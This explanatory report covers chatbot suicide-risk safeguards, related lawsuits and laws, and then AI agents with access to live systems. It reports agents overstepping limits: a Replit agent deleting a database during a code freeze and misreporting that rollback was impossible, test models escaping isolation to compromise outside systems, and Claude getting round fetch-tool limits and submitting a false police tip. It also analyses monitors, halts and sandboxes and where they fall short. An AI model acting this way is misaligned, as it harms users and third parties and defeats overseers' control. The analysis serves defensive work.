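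None of this evidence shows whether the measures reduce suicide attempts. The published results concern replies, flags and alerts, and the companies usually do not know what a user did after closing the app.

### Privacy, wrongful alerts and lost support

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, partly because they expect privacy. But a classifier has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few that involve a crisis, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that users lack the legal protections that cover medical records. OpenAI responds by limiting what it shares. It keeps transcripts out of its alerts and said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

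That restraint can leave no one aware that a user is suicidal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died by suicide. An alert might have reached someone who could help, but people who expect one may not mention their suicidal thoughts. Some people avoid helplines because they fear the police or being hospitalised against their will. An opt-in system accommodates this fear, though it probably misses many of the most isolated people. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who seriously consider suicide often believe they are a burden, and she doubts that a chatbot can persuade them to name a contact.

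Wrongful alerts would remain even if classifiers recognised suicidal thoughts perfectly, because most people who have such thoughts do not go on to kill themselves. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four in every 100 people at high risk would kill themselves over the next couple of years. The usual defence of alerts, that a friend who checks in needlessly does little harm, is convincing when the user has chosen the friend, but weaker when the alert goes to a teenager's parents and they are part of the problem. A human reviewer who sees only the chat may not be able to tell whether they are.

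A company can avoid many risks by ending the conversation and displaying a helpline number, but this may take away a person's only source of support. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025) assessed one open model with the help of 43 therapists and trainees. As users gave more signs of risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which goes against good clinical practice and can feel like abandonment.

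Keeping a user in crisis talking is risky because safeguards are weakest in long conversations. The most defensible approach is probably to continue with the most reliable model available while repeatedly trying to connect the user with a person. This depends on the model staying reliable for hours, so providers should test it in conversations of that length.

### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* reports the complaint's claim that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as he did. The count would include any replies that recommended a suicide helpline, so it does not show what ChatGPT said about suicide. But if the count is right, even very simple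 monitoring software could have detected that something was wrong.

OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied responsibility, according to PolitiFact. The company said that Adam had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. That rule is a poor safeguard, whatever its force as a legal argument, because it relies on a person in crisis to follow it.

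Seven more parties sued OpenAI in November 2025, and a court later combined several of the cases into one proceeding in California. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court. In July 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reported on a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. A mother also sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the company denied her allegations.

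Thirteen complaints against OpenAI followed on 13 and 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Five came from private plaintiffs, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and eight from state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that some safeguards are easy to get round and that the company failed to check properly whether users were children. Under the misrepresentation claim, advertising a safeguard that seldom works could itself create liability, so the test of parental alerts is relevant.

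### Laws that require a crisis protocol

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars companies from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. Companies must publish the protocol, and people injured by a violation can sue. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help.

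From July 2027, companies covered by the Californian law must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This should give outsiders figures from several providers for the first time, but the figures will be hard to interpret. A company might report more referrals because its users are in greater distress, because its classifier detects more users in crisis, or because it shows the banner to people who do not need it.

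## AI agents with access to live computer systems

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing. Unlike a chatbot's reply, an agent's command takes effect at once, without anyone having to read it first.

The customer was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He was building an application by describing it to the agent in ordinary language, and posting about the experiment on X as he went. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. On the ninth day, the agent ran a command that wiped the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

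The instruction was the only safeguard. At the time, Replit used one database for both development and live use, so an agent that could alter test data could also delete real data. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

The agent also told him that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. He tried one anyway, and it restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. That weekend the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code.

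A more serious incident followed in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services. Unlike Replit, which had no barrier between the agent and the live data, OpenAI had a barrier that failed.

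### Instructions and permissions

An instruction is text that a model takes into account when it chooses its next action. A permission is a rule that other software applies after the model has chosen:

1. The model proposes an action, such as deleting a table of customers.
2. The software that runs the agent checks whether this kind of action is on its list of allowed ones.
3. The database checks whether the agent's account has the right to delete.
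4. If both checks succeed, the command runs and the system records it.

An agent that has misunderstood or ignored a code freeze cannot get past the second or third step. This protection, like the trusted backup on the taxiing aircraft, does not depend on the model's judgement. Engineers can also test a rule as exact as "this account cannot delete tables".

An AI agent's real permissions can differ from those its prompt describes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence,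 the configuration of the test environment.

The false statement in the prompt may have made matters worse. Anthropic suspects that the models explained away signs of the real internet because they had been told that everything was simulated. It now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", and to verify the isolation before every test. Instructions are still useful where a model's permissions are broader than its task, because they can make the designers' intentions clear.

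Permissions enforce only what someone wrote down, so an agent can defeat a rule's purpose even when the software applies the rule perfectly. Claude's tool for fetching web pages, for example, opens only addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier results (Simon Willison, 2025). This makes it harder for an attacker to trick the agent into sending private data elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported cases in which Claude had got round limits in its fetch tool.

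### Limits that hold whatever the model does

The usual safeguards for agents are much older than the agents. Companies have long used them against careless employees, faulty scripts and intruders.

| Safeguard | How it limits damage | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | Mistakes during development reach only test data | Someone has to move finished work across, and test data may be unrealistic |
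| Least privilege, meaning only the access a task needs | The agent cannot damage what it cannot reach | Staff must set up access for each task, and the agent gets stuck more often |
| Approval for irreversible actions | A person can refuse a deletion or payment beforehand | Work waits for an answer |
| Backups that the agent cannot alter | Staff can restore what it destroyed | Storage, and the loss of work since the last copy |
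| Spending and rate limits | Total damage has a ceiling | Legitimate bursts of work hit the ceiling too |
| Logs that the agent cannot edit | Others can reconstruct what happened | Storage, privacy and time to read them |
| A way to halt | Harm in progress stops | Some work remains half finished |

Willison (2026) endorses running unattended coding agents in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), restricting their network connections, monitoring them, and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach.

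Some of these measures provide a real guarantee, though about the damage and not about the model. Suppose an agent handles refunds, and the payment system rejects any refund that would take the day's total above $1,000. Then

$$\text{largest possible loss} = \text{daily limit} \times \text{days until someone stops the agent}$$

If AI agents can issue at most $1,000 in refunds a day, a fault that nobody notices for three days loses the company at most $3,000, even if every refund was wrong. The limit has to cover all the agents together, because ten agents with separate limits could lose $30,000 in that time. It also limits only the money paid out, so it doesn't protect customers from being wrongly denied refunds.

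Logs matter partly because an agent's account of its own behaviour is unreliable. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw an empty database. A language model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is true, and the same agent was wrong about the rollback. A log kept by the database would show which command ran, when, and from which account.

### What a backup can undo

The instruction failed to protect Lemkin's project, which was saved because the damage could be reversed. But a backup works only if the agent's account cannot delete or overwrite it, and only if someone discovers the damage while a clean copy still exists.

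An error that goes unnoticed can be harder to repair than a total deletion. Suppose a company copies its database every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. If an agent wipes the database and someone notices the same day, the company loses at most a day's work. If the agent instead enters a wrong price for some products and nobody notices for 40 days, every remaining copy contains the error. Even if someone notices after 20 days, restoring a clean copy would erase 20 days of genuine orders. With a good log, staff can reverse the agent's changes and leave the rest alone.

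Backups can't undo actions that have effects outside the company using the agent. An agent cannot take back a payment to a stranger, stolen data or an email that someone has read. The case for requiring approval in advance is strongest for these actions, and it makes sense to let agents do reversible work with much less supervision.

### Approval requests that people stop reading

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests. The company warned of approval fatigue, in which people who are asked repeatedly stop paying attention to what they approve.

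A 93% approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and so would someone who clicked "yes" without reading. Their answers would differ only on the dangerous request that arrives about once a week. Planting harmless requests that look dangerous would tell the two users apart, much as an employer could use test cases to check recruiters.

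In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let an agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is a sensible way to supervise reversible work, but it is inadequate for irreversible actions such as deleting a database, because the user may step in too late.

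One remedy is for the agent to ask permission less often. Anthropic said in 2025 that running its coding agent in a sandbox had cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, because the agent could act freely inside limits that the operating system enforced. The same reduction would cut the 200 daily requests in the example above to 32. People can also judge a request more easily if it includes the consequence, such as "delete 1,206 records from the live database", rather than only a line of code.

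Another remedy is to have a second model check the agent's actions. Anthropic's auto mode does this with a classifier that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. In the company's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its task. That may well be better than a tired user would do, but the miss rate is still too high when the agent could damage a database that has no backup.

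### A false tip that nobody noticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in the page's form and indicated that it might have information about a killing.

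The police knew nothing of this until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* confirms. The delay includes the time Anthropic took to find the case and the time it took to report it. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator, though not because of Anthropic's safeguards.

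Lemkin could see that his database was empty, but the false tip caused no crash or data loss, and from the agent's side it looked like a completed task. The tip went to the spam folders of the people best placed to notice the mistake. Simple limits on the agent's access would have been a better safeguard than monitoring. The exercise could have used copies of the pages, or let the agent read live sites but not submit forms.

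Anthropic's October report lists this case among several kinds of unintended action. Besides getting around the fetch tool's limits, Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and accessed data that should have required a token or a fee. Anthropic attributes most of this to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and that it has notified every government agency involved.

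Anthropic was already monitoring its employees' coding agents, but detection in its evaluations had been weak because it generally reviewed only a sample of them, and only after they had run. As in Utah's prescription pilots, a small random sample is likely to miss a rare failure. Flagging more cases does not help if reviewers then dismiss them, and Anthropic also found that its reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives.

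Finding incidents in old records is also hard. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among them. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

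This search is much better, and it is reassuring that it found the four known cases again. But four cases make a small test, since a scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The four also came from the same partner's tests and involved the same kind of mistake, so they are weak evidence of how well the scan detects other kinds.

Outsiders depend almost entirely on the companies to disclose what they find. Anthropic withholds the names of most affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it prevents anyone else from checking that the impact was minimal. OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree, an internal safety group decides whether to publish it. Employees can therefore force a decision, but the company still makes it.

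### Isolation and the 35-second halt

Anthropic responded to its October findings by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It had already introduced a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

There is good evidence for cutting off AI agents' internet access. The UK government's AI Security Institute used to deliberately leave internet access on in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). This rate should not be applied to ordinary use, because the model ran without its usual safeguards on a task that rewards getting past obstacles. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

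OpenAI described its own changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. A detailed Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the company relies on different safeguards at each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI does not trust the model's training to prevent harm, so it trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation that its strongest models continually try to break. When employees start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Isolation then offers much less protection, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour, classifiers and monitoring. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

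An incident in September shows why OpenAI wanted a faster way to stop training jobs. OpenAI had announced stricter isolation and continuous monitoring in August, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. On 20 September, an agent in training still got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

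A central system called Control Room can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. The delay occurs because those computers store a job's permission to continue for a short time before checking it again. If Control Room fails, the output of the most advanced research models stops by default.

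The 35 seconds start only when someone orders a halt. In September, a quick halt would have helped little if people spent most of the two and a half hours deciding whether to order one. OpenAI has therefore automated the decision in the clearest case, so that a training job stops without waiting for a person if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

If a halt takes 35 seconds to take effect, an agent that acts every five seconds will take seven more actions before it stops. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, and a group of that size would take 70,000 more actions. Stopping an agent's output does not by itself stop a program the agent has already started. A halt is useful against harm that builds up over minutes or hours, but a deletion takes less than a second, and only restricted permissions or a backup can protect against that.

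### The price in lost usefulness

Protecting live systems from AI agents is expensive. TechSpot reports an estimate that OpenAI's monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring and paused most new features. Large laboratories can afford this more easily than a firm with three programmers, although separate databases and protected backups are cheap for firms of any size.

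Limits on access also make agents worse at their work. A coding agent without internet access cannot look up current documentation or download a missing component, and evaluators who test a model offline cannot see how it behaves on the live web. If an agent stops to ask for access ten times an hour, its user may give it full access to get something done. A tight limit can therefore protect less than a looser one that users leave on.

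Blocking an agent can provoke the behaviour the block was meant to prevent. Anthropic says agents often look for workarounds when a task turns out to be impossible, and it now asks testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution. Operators can reduce the problem by giving the agent an accepted way to report that it is stuck and training it to stop once it has done so. Anthropic is changing its training to make workarounds less likely, which may let operators relax some limits later.

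Limits on an agent's access interfere with some tasks much more than others. Replit's customers lost little when the company separated their development and live databases, because an agent can build and test an application without touching live data. An agent that answers a company's email has to read messages and send replies, so it would be useless without that access. Its operator could have it draft replies for a person to send, but would then need someone with time to read them.
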